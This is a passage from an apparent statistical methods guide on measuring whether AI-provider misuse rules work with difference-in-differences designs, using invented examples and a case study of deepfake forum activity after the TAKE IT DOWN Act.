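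Poisson regression estimates the same percentage effect whatever currency the bribes are measured in. The average bribe fell from 10,527 to 465 meticais for products with the tariff cut, and from 4,742 to 1,172 for the comparison products. If bribes in the first group had fallen by the same proportion as in the comparison group, they would have averaged about 2,602 meticais. The actual average was 82% lower. Adding information about the shipments to the regression changes the estimate to 72%.

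The percentage change estimated by a Poisson regression is a change in the average, which a few very active people can dominate. Chen and Roth suggest other measures for researchers who care more about the typical person.

### When a rule starts on different dates

Providers sometimes introduce a rule country by country. The traditional tool for such staggered rollouts is two-way fixed-effects regression, which has a term for each country, a term for each period and a single effect that applies once a country has the rule. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of all the possible comparisons between two groups over two periods. Some of these compare a country that has just got the rule with one that already had it.

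| Invented rollout: misuse per 100,000 conversations | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (rule from July) | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Country B (rule from August) | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Country C (no rule) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only the rule changes misuse in this table. It prevents 5 cases per 100,000 in a country's first month under the rule and 15 in the second, perhaps because bans accumulate. Suppose first that the analyst has data only for A and B. Between June and July, misuse falls by 5 in A and stays level in B, which gives the correct effect of −5. Between July and August, misuse falls by 5 in B but by 10 in A, so B's new rule appears to *raise* misuse by 5. The regression weights the two comparisons equally, so the estimated effect is zero.

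Adding Country C improves the result to −5, but the average of the three true effects (−5, −15 and −5) is −8.3, because the regression gives the −15 no weight. Dube, Girardi and colleagues (2023), in *A Local Projections Approach to Difference-in-Differences*, explain that this error comes from using countries as comparisons while their own misuse is still responding to the rule. If the effect in A had stayed at −5, using A as a comparison for B would not have caused the error.

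Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). They estimate a separate effect for each starting date and each period, and compare only with places that don't yet have the rule. The July estimate for country A uses B and C as the comparison, while the August estimates for A and B use only C. The analyst then decides how to average the results, for example over all countries or by the number of months since the rule began. If every country eventually gets the rule, no country is left to compare with after the last one starts.

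This approach can be imprecise when misuse is rare because, as Lee points out, it measures each change from the single period before the rule and discards the earlier ones. The invented consumer group had 500 cases per million conversations over July and August. If the provider used only the last week as its baseline, the baseline would contain about 56 cases, and its random error would grow from about 4% to 13%. Lee's own method uses all the earlier periods. Gardner, Thakral and colleagues (2024) also use them all in *Two-Stage Differences in Differences*. They first estimate the country and period terms from observations without the rule, then subtract them from the rest. In the table, this method predicts 50 for every cell and gives the correct average of −8.3.

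The extra precision depends on the older data being a good guide. Lee notes that the single-period baseline can be less biased when trends are not parallel, and more precise when errors persist strongly from one period to the next. A compromise is to use the last month or two before the rule as the baseline period, instead of the last week.

### Why millions of conversations may amount to a few observations

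Suppose the invented provider checks one million conversations in each of its eight cells. A regression with one row per conversation and ordinary standard errors would treat these as eight million independent observations, although the provider made only one decision, about one type of account. If a new way around the safeguards had spread among consumers that September, it could have affected any consumer conversation. Checking more conversations would let the provider measure the resulting rise in misuse more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the rule had caused it.

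The variance of a cell's rate therefore has two parts:

variance of the rate = variance of group shocks + (variance of one conversation / number of conversations)

The error in the average for each cell (one group in one period) combines a group shock, which moves the whole group in that period, with sampling error from individuals. Only the sampling error shrinks as the number of individuals grows. Brewer, Crossley and Joyce (2018), in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences Revisited*, conclude that when cells are large, precision depends almost entirely on the number of cells, not individuals.

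Dividing the data into weeks creates more cells, but shocks often last longer than a week. If 80% of each week's shock carries over to the next, nine weeks give no more information about the average than two independent weeks would. Ibrahim and Zaki found this kind of persistence on Reddit, where the variation in changes across communities kept growing as the two periods moved further apart. They estimated that the smallest fall their study could reliably detect was about 14%, and concluded that more months of data wouldn't lower that threshold.

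Brewer and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration that ignoring persistence produces too many false positives. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan assigned imaginary laws to US states and estimated their effects on real earnings data. A test at the 5% level should have found an effect for about 5% of these laws. It found one for 44% when the standard errors allowed for shocks shared within a state and year but treated each year as independent.

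The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which allows errors within each group to be correlated in any way over time. Wooldridge recommends clustering at the level where the policy was assigned. His food-assistance data cover more than 500,000 people, but he clusters them into 682 areas. The invented provider could split its accounts into 40 countries, but the rule would still apply by account type, and anything that affected all consumers would affect every country at once.

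Persistence can also affect the estimate itself when an outcome depends directly on its own earlier values. If half of any change in misuse carries over to the next week, a rule that directly prevents 2 cases per 100,000 each week will prevent 2 in the first week, 3 in the second and eventually almost 4. In *It's About Time (Series)*, Cornwall and Wentland (2025) regard the larger figure as an inflated estimate of the policy's effect and recommend adding the previous period's outcome to the regression. But for a provider that wants to know how much misuse fell, the accumulated effect is part of the answer. Separating the direct effect from the accumulated one matters more when another service, whose users have different habits, wants to predict what the same rule would do there.

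### Options when there are few groups

Clustered standard errors are reliable with many groups, but AI studies may have only a handful. In earlier experiments that tested for effects of imaginary laws, the unadjusted clustered errors gave false positives 9% of the time with ten states and 11% with six. Brewer and colleagues brought the rate to within about a percentage point of the intended 5% with two adjustments. They multiply the regression's residuals by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of groups, and take the critical value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The adjustments fail when the numbers of treated and comparison groups are very unequal.

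A method that avoids false positives can still miss real effects. With 30 years of earnings data from six states, three of them under the policy, a true 5% rise in earnings had only a 17% chance of being statistically significant. The rise would have to be 16% to have an 80% chance. Modelling the persistence of shocks improved these chances considerably.

The wild cluster bootstrap is an alternative for small or unbalanced sets of groups. The analyst fits the regression on the assumption that the policy had no effect, then randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each group's residuals and repeats the test many times. The real result is significant if few of the artificial ones are as extreme. The groups must be independent of each other, but they can differ in how noisy they are. The method still becomes unreliable if only one or two groups have the policy. Ibrahim and Zaki report both kinds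 of test. For a set of six communities devoted to casual questions, where posts fell by 18%, the ordinary p-value was 0.002 and the bootstrap gave 0.01. (They attribute the fall to a trend that began years before ChatGPT.)

In a permutation test, the analyst pretends that each possible set of groups was the treated one, recalculates the estimate each time, and ranks the real estimate among the results. This assumes the groups are interchangeable apart from the policy, which is hard to defend if the provider chose the country with the worst misuse. The number of groups also limits how small the p-value can be. With one treated group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10 if there are ten groups in total, and reaching 5% requires at least 20.

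Analysts can instead estimate the effect at earlier dates when nothing happened and compare the real result with those estimates. Ibrahim and Zaki did this for 66 dates but warn against treating the spread of these estimates as a standard error, because neighbouring periods share most of their months.

Lee's method for very small samples works even with just one treated group and two comparison groups. It reduces each group's history to one number, such as its average rate after the rule minus its average rate before, and compares these numbers with an ordinary t-test. The result is exact if the errors in these numbers are independent, normally distributed and equally variable in every group. Averaging over many periods makes the normal distribution more plausible, but it doesn't make a small country's rate as stable as a large one's.

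Exact inference can still be very imprecise. Suppose the business accounts consist of two products, whose misuse rates rose by 2 and 4 points while the consumer rate fell by 6. The difference-in-differences is again −9, but three groups leave only one degree of freedom, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −31 to +13. With ten comparison products whose changes had the same spread, the interval would run from about −12 to −6. Both intervals account only for chance variation, not for the seasonal error in the −9 estimate.

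With one treated group and one comparison group, as in the main example, none of these methods can separate the rule's effect from a shock to one of the groups. The provider would have to judge the size of such shocks from how much the gap between the groups varied in earlier periods, and assume that shocks in autumn 2026 were no larger.

### How many conversations the invented study needs

Suppose for now that there are no group shocks, that conversations are independent and that every label is correct. With one million conversations in each cell, the invented rates correspond to between 240 and 500 cases. The standard error of the logarithm of the Poisson ratio is the square root of the sum of one over each count:

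√(1/500 + 1/440 + 1/300 + 1/330 + 1/400 + 1/360 + 1/240 + 1/260) = √0.0239 = 0.155

The effect on the log scale is ln(0.963) = −0.038, about a quarter of its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 29% fall in misuse to a 30% rise, so eight million conversations provide almost no information about the effect of a rule that prevented 3.7% of misuse.

An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors in size to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80%). The standard error must therefore fall to 0.038 / 2.8 = 0.0135. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the provider needs about (0.155 / 0.0135)² = 132 times as many conversations, or 132 million per cell and more than a billion in total.

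More than half of the estimate's variance comes from subtracting the earlier year. The four cells from 2026 contribute 0.0106, and the four from 2025 contribute 0.0133 because lower rates that year produced fewer cases. The total is about 2.25 times the variance for 2026 alone. Averaging two earlier years with similar counts would reduce that ratio to about 1.6.

A provider that skips the seasonal correction would estimate a fall of 20% from the 2026 figures, with a confidence interval from 2% to 35%. That result is statistically significant, but it mostly reflects a seasonal pattern, and the corrected estimate is not significant. The uncorrected estimate is wrong but looks more convincing because its confidence interval is narrower.

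Comparing only the two autumns would also halve the variance of the corrected estimate. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same calendar months one year apart in this way. The comparison assumes that, without the policy change, the gap between the groups would have been the same in both years. In the invented data, this is true of the gap as a ratio, because the consumer rate was five thirds of the business rate in both summers, but not of the gap in points, so a comparison in points would again give the false increase of 1.

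The linear model requires fewer conversations. Its estimate of −3 has a standard error of 5.3, so the provider would need about 25 million conversations per cell. This number is lower partly because 3 points is a larger effect than 3.7%, and partly because the cells with the fewest cases add the least noise when the analyst measures changes in points. The smaller sample is not a reason to prefer points if misuse changes proportionally.

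Group shocks raise these requirements, and beyond some point adding conversations no longer helps. The last column of this table shows the requirements if each cell's rate also varies independently by 1%.

| Conversations per cell | Standard error without shocks | Smallest detectable fall without shocks | Smallest detectable fall with 1% shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.155 | 35% | 36% |
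| 10 million | 0.049 | 13% | 15% |
| 132 million | 0.013 | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| Unlimited | 0 | Any | 7.6% |

Even with unlimited conversations, a study could detect a fall of 3.7% only if the shocks were smaller than about 0.5%. Few services are likely to be that stable, given how often they release models and gain users.

Repeat offenders are another source of error. If each misusing account had ten misuse conversations in a cell, 500 cases would come from only 50 accounts. The variance would be ten times as large, and the standard error would rise from 0.155 to about 0.49. The provider can allow for this by clustering on accounts, in addition to checking for group shocks. Sampling a small share of a very large log also helps, because few accounts then appear more than once.

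The provider should calculate the smallest detectable effect before it looks at the results, because a study this imprecise can easily fail to detect the effect of a useful rule. Even without group shocks or repeat offenders, a study with one million conversations per cell would have about a 70% chance of missing a one-fifth reduction in misuse.

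## Checking whether the two groups would have moved together

The estimate of −3 assumes that, without the rule, the gap between consumer and business misuse rates would have changed by the same amount in autumn 2026 as in autumn 2025. Nobody can observe an autumn 2026 without the rule, so analysts check whether the same assumption held in periods before the rule.

### Reading an event study

An event study estimates the gap between the groups separately for each period before and after a policy change. The last period before the change is usually the baseline, so its estimate is zero by construction. Suppose the hypothetical provider has records from January 2025 and removes the seasonal pattern by subtracting the previous year's gap.

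| Invented example: points per 100,000 conversations | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | May–Jun | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between consumers and businesses, 2026 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 11 |
| The same gap, 2025 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Corrected gap (2026 minus 2025) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Event-study estimate (corrected gap minus 4) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The earlier estimates stay within a point of zero and the fall comes only after the rule, as an analyst would hope. If the estimates had been +9, +6, +3, 0 and −3, the last one would continue a steady decline, and there would be no reason to credit the rule. If an early announcement had already lowered the summer consumer rate by 2, the baseline would be too low and the estimates would be +1, +3, +2, 0 and −1.

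Most plots show a 95% confidence interval around each estimate. With 20 earlier periods, about one interval will exclude zero by chance, so a single such interval is weak evidence that the groups were moving differently.

*Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (Roth, 2024) shows that some software draws misleading plots. Suppose the gap between the two groups falls by 1 point every period and the policy has no effect. If every period is compared with the last one before the policy, the estimates are +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 and −3, a straight line. By default, the R package for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses that baseline only for the later periods, and compares each earlier period with the one just before it. The same data then give −1, −1, −1, −1, −2 and −3, a flat line that bends downwards when the policy starts. The default plots for some other methods,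 including the two-stage method of Gardner and colleagues, show a sudden jump instead. The Callaway and Sant'Anna package has a setting that corrects its plot by using the same baseline throughout.

### Why passing a test of earlier trends proves little

Two groups can move together for years and then separate for reasons unrelated to the policy. Researchers often test whether any estimate from before the policy differs significantly from zero and go ahead if none does, but this test can't rule out such a separation. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from the economists Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang, in which boys' and girls' average heights rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Some boys have bar mitzvahs at about that age, but these don't cause the divergence.

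The test may also be too weak to detect a difference that already exists. With one million conversations per cell, the estimate of −3 had a standard error of 5.3, and the earlier estimates would be about as imprecise. Suppose the corrected gap had been falling by 3 points every period, which would produce the whole estimate even if the rule had no effect. A test comparing May and June with July and August would detect this only about 9% of the time. If the decline was steady, comparing January and February with July and August would give a difference of 9 points, but even that would have only about a 40% chance of being significant.

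The provider needs about 25 million conversations per cell for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3 points. Even with a sample that large, the test on the last two periods would miss a decline of 1.5 points per period, half the estimated effect, about 70% of the time.

Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution*, explains the problem with a simple case. Suppose there is a baseline period, one other period before the policy, and one after it, and the estimates for the two non-baseline periods are equally precise. If the policy has no effect and the groups drift apart steadily, the two estimates are equally far from zero. A drift that the pre-policy test detects half the time will therefore also produce a false effect half the time, ten times as often as a 5% test should.

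Roth examined 12 published economics papers with available data and calculated how steep a steady drift would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time. The bias from such a drift was often about as large as the effect the paper reported, and sometimes larger. Roth cautions that journals may favour papers without statistically significant earlier trends, so the sample may contain more weak tests than research as a whole.

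Going ahead only when the test finds no significant difference can make the bias worse. Suppose the corrected gap falls by 2 points every period, the rule has no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. Relative to the summer baseline, the true value is +2 for May and June and −2 for autumn. The study is more likely to pass when chance has made the summer gap look too large, because that error moves the May and June estimate closer to zero. The same error also makes the autumn estimate more negative. If the errors in each period are independent and equally large, the estimated effect of the rule, which should be zero, averages −2 across all such studies and about −2.4 across those that pass.

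Passing the test can still make a false finding less likely. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports simulations with no true effect and a drift of 0.10 standard deviations per period. A false effect appeared in 72% of all runs but in only 25% of those that passed the test, which is still five times the intended 5%. Roth's results vary from paper to paper. With a drift that the test would catch half the time, requiring a pass lowered the share of false findings from 49% to 28% in one case and raised it from 49% to 75% in another.

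Very large logs create the opposite problem. Roth and colleagues expect that, with enough precision, researchers will nearly always reject the hypothesis that earlier trends were exactly parallel. A provider with billions of conversations could fail the test over a difference too small to matter.

Equivalence tests deal with both problems by reversing the burden of proof. The analyst chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance, and the study passes only with strong evidence that the real difference is smaller. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applies such tests to data from a 2004 study of policing and car theft, and concludes that the reported effects may reflect differences in trends that the usual tests could not detect. This standard is hard to meet when misuse is rare. If the invented provider accepts a difference of up to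 1.5 points, it needs about 34 million conversations per cell to pass, even if the estimated difference is zero.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, also decide in advance how large the earlier differences can acceptably be. If the differences fall below that limit, they assume that later ones are no worse and widen the confidence interval to allow for them. The interval remains valid after the study has passed the test, which answers one of Roth's main objections. They apply the method to Vietnam's abolition of some elected local councils in 2009. Two outcomes, cultural programmes and tap water, passed, and both intervals included zero. A third, agricultural centres, failed, so they did not report an estimate for it.

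### Bounds on the estimate of −3

A provider can also ask how badly the assumption would have to fail before its conclusion changed. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, limit the later departures from parallel trends to a multiple of the earlier ones:

largest departure after the policy ≤ M × largest departure before it

A departure is a change in the gap from one period to the next that the policy did not cause. In the invented event study, the corrected gap changed by +2, −1 and 0 before the rule, so the largest departure was 2. If the departure after the rule is at most M times as large, and we ignore sampling error, the effect lies between −3 − 2M and −3 + 2M.

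| M (how large later departures may be, relative to the largest earlier one) | Possible effects of the rule in the invented example |
|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends hold exactly) | −3 |
| 0.5 | −4 to −2 |
| 1 | −5 to −1 |
| 1.5 | −6 to 0 |
| 2 | −7 to +1 |

Suppose that in autumn 2026 factors other than the rule moved the gap between the two groups by no more than 2 cases per 100,000 conversations, the largest movement in any earlier period. The rule then prevented between 1 and 5 cases per 100,000 conversations. If those factors could have moved the gap 1.5 times as far, we can no longer conclude that the rule reduced misuse. Someone who doubts the result would therefore have to argue that they moved it by at least 3 cases per 100,000 that autumn.

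Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when the numbers of periods before and after the policy are similar. The invented provider's record has only three earlier changes, and a longer record might well contain a larger one. The range also widens with time, because departures can add up. For November and December, M = 1 would allow a total departure of 4 points in either direction.

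Sampling error widens the range further. With one million conversations per cell, chance alone could easily produce an apparent departure of 5 points, so the provider couldn't be confident that the largest true departure was 2 points. Rambachan and Roth's software, HonestDiD, calculates confidence intervals that allow for this uncertainty.

If the groups drift apart gradually, it makes more sense to limit how much the rate of drift can change. Suppose the corrected gap had been falling by exactly 1 point per period. If that trend continued, it would account for 1 point of the 3-point drop, leaving an effect of −2. If that rate could change by up to 1 point, the effect would be between −3 and −1. This limit suits slow changes in who uses a service better than sudden shocks.

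Roth and colleagues also describe using two comparison groups, one expected to change by more than the treated group and the other by less. Suppose the invented rule had skipped one country with many students, where the consumer rate fell by 4 while the business rate rose by 3. If the treated consumers' rate would have changed by between −4 and +3 without the rule, then its actual fall of 6 means the rule's effect was between −9 and −2. Calculating this range requires no data from 2025, but it depends on the seasonal swing being smaller among the treated consumers than in the student-heavy country.

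### Placebo tests and several earlier periods

In a placebo test, the analyst repeats the calculation where the policy cannot have had an effect. A result far from zero suggests that something else is moving the groups apart.

The provider can rerun the estimate as if the rule had begun earlier, using only data from before it actually began. In the event study above, false start dates in March, May and July give "effects" of +2, −1 and 0. The real estimate of −3 is farther from zero than any of these, but three false dates are too few to show that it is unusual. This test also can't detect a disturbance that occurs only in September.

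If the invented provider's records went back another year, it could test September directly by pretending that the rule began in September 2025 and using 2024 for the seasonal correction. The difference-in-differences for 2025 was −6, so if the figure for 2024 had been −4, the test would show an effect of −2 even though no rule had begun. Seasonal swings would then differ from year to year by almost as much as the estimated effect of the actual rule.

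The analyst can check whether other events in the same autumn caused the change by repeating the calculation for a harm category that the rule does not cover. If the rule concerns malware, for example, that category could be fraud. A similar relative fall in fraud would suggest a cause that affects consumers in general, such as an influx of students. But the rule itself could also reduce fraud if the provider bans people for malware who were also committing fraud, so categories that share few users with the targeted one make better placebos.

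Egami and Yamauchi's *Using Multiple Pretreatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs* gives three uses for data from several periods before treatment. The first is the placebo test just described.

The extra periods can also make the estimate more precise. In the invented data, using each of the four earlier periods in turn as the baseline gives estimates of −2, −4, −3 and −3, which average −3. If every period has an independent error of the same size, using two baseline periods instead of one reduces the variance by a quarter. Using the extra periods requires the groups to have moved in parallel throughout the longer period.

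The third use is to allow for a steady drift, with the sequential difference-in-differences described earlier. If the earlier trends look parallel, Egami and Yamauchi's "double" method averages the ordinary and sequential estimates, with weights that minimise the variance. If they don't, but the drift seems steady, it uses only the sequential estimate. If neither assumption is plausible, Egami and Yamauchi think no credible estimate is possible without stronger assumptions.

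The outcomes a researcher reports can depend on the choice of test. Egami and Yamauchi also analysed the Vietnamese data and, using an ordinary test, found a significant earlier difference for tap water (p = 0.045). Tap water passed Mikhaeil and Harshaw's test because the difference was below their limit.

According to a World Bank blog post, ten earlier periods are more reassuring than a few, because a difference in trends has had more chances to appear. Roth adds that old data may not help if only recent events matter, and gives the example of checking trends in years before 2019 for a study of COVID-19 cases. An AI service's logs from two years ago may cover a different model and mostly different users, so a long record of parallel movement is weaker evidence about next autumn than it would be in a stable industry.

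### How much do users change, and how much do the users get replaced?

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined this with English-language conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. To follow people from roughly their first conversation, they excluded anyone who had used the service before April. They took two samples. One contained about 1,000 conversations from each day, regardless of user. The other contained every conversation from 11,905 users, with about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49 and about 250 who were active on 50 or more days.

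In the daily samples, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users' messages became 6–10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, while the changes in the population were about three times as large. Hicke and Tomlinson compared users who had joined at different times and found that newcomers with different habits were driving the trends.

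The study did not measure misuse, and the ratio of three may not apply to other services. The daily sample excluded everyone active before April, so newcomers probably influenced it more than they influenced Copilot's full traffic. People who misuse a service may also change their habits faster than other users, especially when a rule blocks what they were doing. Still, if newcomers can change ordinary use this much in six months, two groups that attract different newcomers are unlikely to stay exactly parallel.

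Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found huge spikes in its later months. Many prompts followed identical templates for tasks such as translation, which suggests automated use, so they dropped the data from September 2024 onwards. In a study of misuse, a single automated job could add many thousands of harmless conversations to one group and suddenly lower its misuse rate.

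### Following fixed accounts or sampling all traffic

A sample of all traffic measures changes across the whole service, including those caused by new users. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (2023) notes that most difference-in-differences estimators assume the make-up of the groups stays the same. Following a fixed list of accounts removes the effect of newcomers, and the Copilot results suggest this would flatten the earlier trends. However, the list leaves out people who join later, and a new rule may affect them most.

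Bans create a more serious problem. Suppose the provider lists every consumer account active in July and August 2026, and these accounts have 500 misuse conversations among 1,000,000, a rate of 50 per 100,000. In September, ordinary enforcement unrelated to the new rule removes accounts responsible for 100 of the 500. The other accounts carry on as before, so the rate on the list falls to about 40. In the full traffic, new offenders replace the banned ones and the rate stays at 50. If the provider bans hardly any business accounts, using the fixed list produces a false effect of about −10 per 100,000.

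The event study would not reveal this mistake. Every account on the list was still open in July, so bans can't have removed any of them earlier. The estimates could be flat before the rule and fall afterwards, which is the pattern that normally suggests a real effect.

The provider can reduce the problem by making the same kind of list for July and August 2025 and following it into that autumn. If ordinary enforcement removed a similar share of misuse in both years, subtracting the 2025 result cancels the false fall. Leaving banned accounts out of both periods would not solve the problem, because the analysis would then cover only people who were never banned. *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) studies this situation, in which researchers follow the same individuals but some outcomes are missing for reasons related to the outcome itself.

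A provider with enough data should report results for both the full traffic and established accounts, because the two samples measure different things. If misuse falls in the full traffic but not among established accounts, the provider should check whether the rule deterred new offenders or the mix of newcomers changed. Comparing new accounts' first month of activity before and after the rule, in both groups, would help distinguish these explanations.

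### Model releases, jailbreaks and the choice of scale

Even with stable users, a sudden event can affect one group more than the other. A provider may release a new model in its consumer app weeks before business customers switch to it. A new jailbreak may spread on social media and work in the consumer app but not in business products with extra filters. If such a jailbreak appeared in mid-September and added 4 points to the invented consumer rate for the two months, the estimate would be −3 when the true effect was −7. If the provider had instead fixed an old jailbreak that week, the estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of the fix to the rule.

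Flat earlier trends offer little protection against such an event, because it may have no precedent in the data. To choose M, the provider can measure how much the gap moved around its previous model releases and known jailbreaks. If the autumn included a much bigger release than any before it, M = 1 is too optimistic. Weekly or daily estimates also help, because a jump two weeks after the rule, on the day a jailbreak appeared, is hard to attribute to the rule.

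These checks also depend on whether the analyst measures changes in points or proportions. Trends that are parallel in rates may not be parallel in logarithms, so an event study that is flat on one scale doesn't justify using the other. If neither rate moved much before the rule, both plots will look flat, and the analyst will have to choose the scale on other grounds.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show when the choice of functional form would not matter. The population would have to consist of people effectively assigned to the two groups at random, people whose outcomes would have kept the same distribution over time without the policy, or both. AI services whose business and consumer users differ, and whose traffic keeps changing, are unlikely to meet this condition.

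Yes-or-no outcomes are a limited exception. If each conversation is coded as 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise, replacing 1 and 0 with any other two numbers preserves parallel trends. Taking the logarithm of a group's misuse rate may not preserve them, because it transforms the average instead of the individual outcomes.

For outcomes measured per account, Roth and Sant'Anna's test can show that the choice of scale matters. Suppose that before the rule, 1 in every 10,000 consumer accounts had five or more misuse conversations a month, while the figure for business accounts fell from 3 to 1 per 10,000 over the study period. If parallel trends held on every scale, the consumer figure without the rule would also have fallen by 2, from 1 to −1 per 10,000, which is impossible. Parallel trends therefore could not hold on every scale, and the provider would have to justify the one it used.

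## When the policy affects the comparison group or moves misuse elsewhere

Researchers use event studies and placebo tests to check whether something other than the rule might have made consumer and business misuse rates diverge. But the rule can also change the business rate, which violates the no-spillover assumption. Trends from before the rule can't reveal this spillover, because it usually starts when the rule does.

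Some of the people the rule blocks may continue their misuse in an account, product or region it doesn't cover. People in the comparison group may also hear about the rule and become more cautious. Misuse may also move to another provider, which leaves the comparison group unchanged, but the original provider can't tell from its logs whether the misuse moved or stopped.

### How spillovers bias the estimate

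Suppose two groups have equal traffic, neither misuse rate would have changed without the rule, and the treated group's rate falls by 6.

| Invented example: change in misuse per 100,000 conversations | Treated group | Comparison group | Difference-in-differences | Net change, all providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | −6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 of the 6 move to the comparison group | −6 | +2 | −8 | −4 |
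| Publicity lowers misuse in the comparison group | −6 | −2 | −4 | −8 |
| 2 of the 6 move to another provider | −6 | 0 | −6 | −4 |

If the rule reduces misuse in the treated group by 6 cases but 2 of them move to the comparison group, the net fall is 4. The estimate is −8, because the calculation subtracts the comparison group's rise from the treated group's change. If publicity about the rule instead reduces misuse in the comparison group by 2 cases, the estimate is −4, although the rule prevented 6 cases in the treated group alone. The calculation subtracts the comparison group's fall as if it would have happened without the rule.

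Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, proves the general formula:

difference-in-differences = total effect on the treated group − average spillover on the comparison group

In the example, −8 = −6 − 2 and −4 = −6 − (−2). The total effect compares the policy as introduced with no policy, so it includes any influence treated users have on each other. Butts distinguishes it from the direct effect, which is the policy's effect on a unit when no other unit nearby has it. A small trial comes closer to measuring the direct effect. If a provider tests a filter on one account in a hundred, few people have a reason to look for a way around it. Once every account has the filter, someone may find and share a workaround, and misuse may fall by less than it did in the trial.

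The bias also depends on the relative size of the groups:

rise in comparison rate = displaced cases per 100,000 treated conversations × (treated traffic / comparison traffic)

If the treated group has ten times as much traffic as the comparison group, the same displacement raises the comparison rate by 20 and the estimate becomes −26. If the comparison group has ten times as much traffic as the treated group, its rate rises by only 0.2 and the estimate is −6.2. A large comparison group therefore keeps the estimate close to the true fall in the treated group, but makes displacement very hard to notice.

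The main example may have this problem too. In autumn 2026 the invented consumer rate fell by 2 points more than in 2025, and the business rate rose by 1 point more. The estimate of −3 assumes that the extra business point reflects a trend that consumers shared. If that point came from displaced consumers instead, the rule lowered the consumer rate by only 2 points, and with equal traffic the net fall was 1 point. The provider needs further evidence to separate the shared trend, the effect on consumers and the effect on businesses, because the seasonally corrected data contain only two changes.

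### Deepfake forums after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for displacement after two events in 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a critical service provider.

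The researchers collected weekly data from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites that host such material. They name 4chan but call the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. On each site, they used a method called synthetic control to compare the sections where deepfakes are common with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections that had followed a similar trend before the House vote. This comparison is meant to measure spillover directly, since displaced activity would arrive in the deepfake sections.

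| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap after 28 April | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 0.535 |
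| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |

The gaps are numbers of posts or people per week, so their size depends on how busy each section is. Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the study, so its gap is about half that average. The gap is about a third of the average on 4chan's board and about a ninth in Website B's AI section.

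The p-values come from a permutation test. On 4chan, the researchers could rank the requests board against only nine others, so 0.100 was the lowest possible p-value. They count it as significant, but it doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. The 4chan figure includes every post on the board, although 86.1% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for deepfakes.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mostly moved activity to other sites rather than suppressing it. The evidence that deepfake activity did not fall on these three sites is fairly strong, but why it rose is much less clear. The law and the shutdown came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. On Website A, posting began to diverge from the comparison in mid-March, around a British deadline for sites to assess the risk of illegal content. Moving the start date to 16 March gives similar gaps of 762.7 posts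 and 102.7 contributors, but it can't show whether users were anticipating the US law, reacting to the British one or responding to something else. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its last weeks before the vote were abnormal.

The researchers also didn't follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to the other sites. They cite a count of 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over its roughly seven-year life, or about 130 a week. Website A's weekly increase alone was more than five times that average. MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, but posts displaced at its average rate would explain only a small part of the rise. Better image generators or new users could explain some of the rest.

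The comparison sections may have changed too. If members of Website A posted fewer real celebrity photos because they had switched to deepfakes, the comparison section's post count would fall and the gap would look too large. On Website B, users choose their own labels, so the rise in "AI-generated" posts and the apparent fall in "celebrities" posts could partly reflect relabelling.

Even so, anyone who measured only MrDeepfakes would have recorded a 100% fall. The same problem arises with tools for making deepfakes. The model-sharing site Civitai banned deepfake content of real people, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation suggesting that about 5,000 models for making such content then moved to another site, Hugging Face. People can also still run copies they had already downloaded on their own computers, where no provider keeps logs.

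### How readily people switch services

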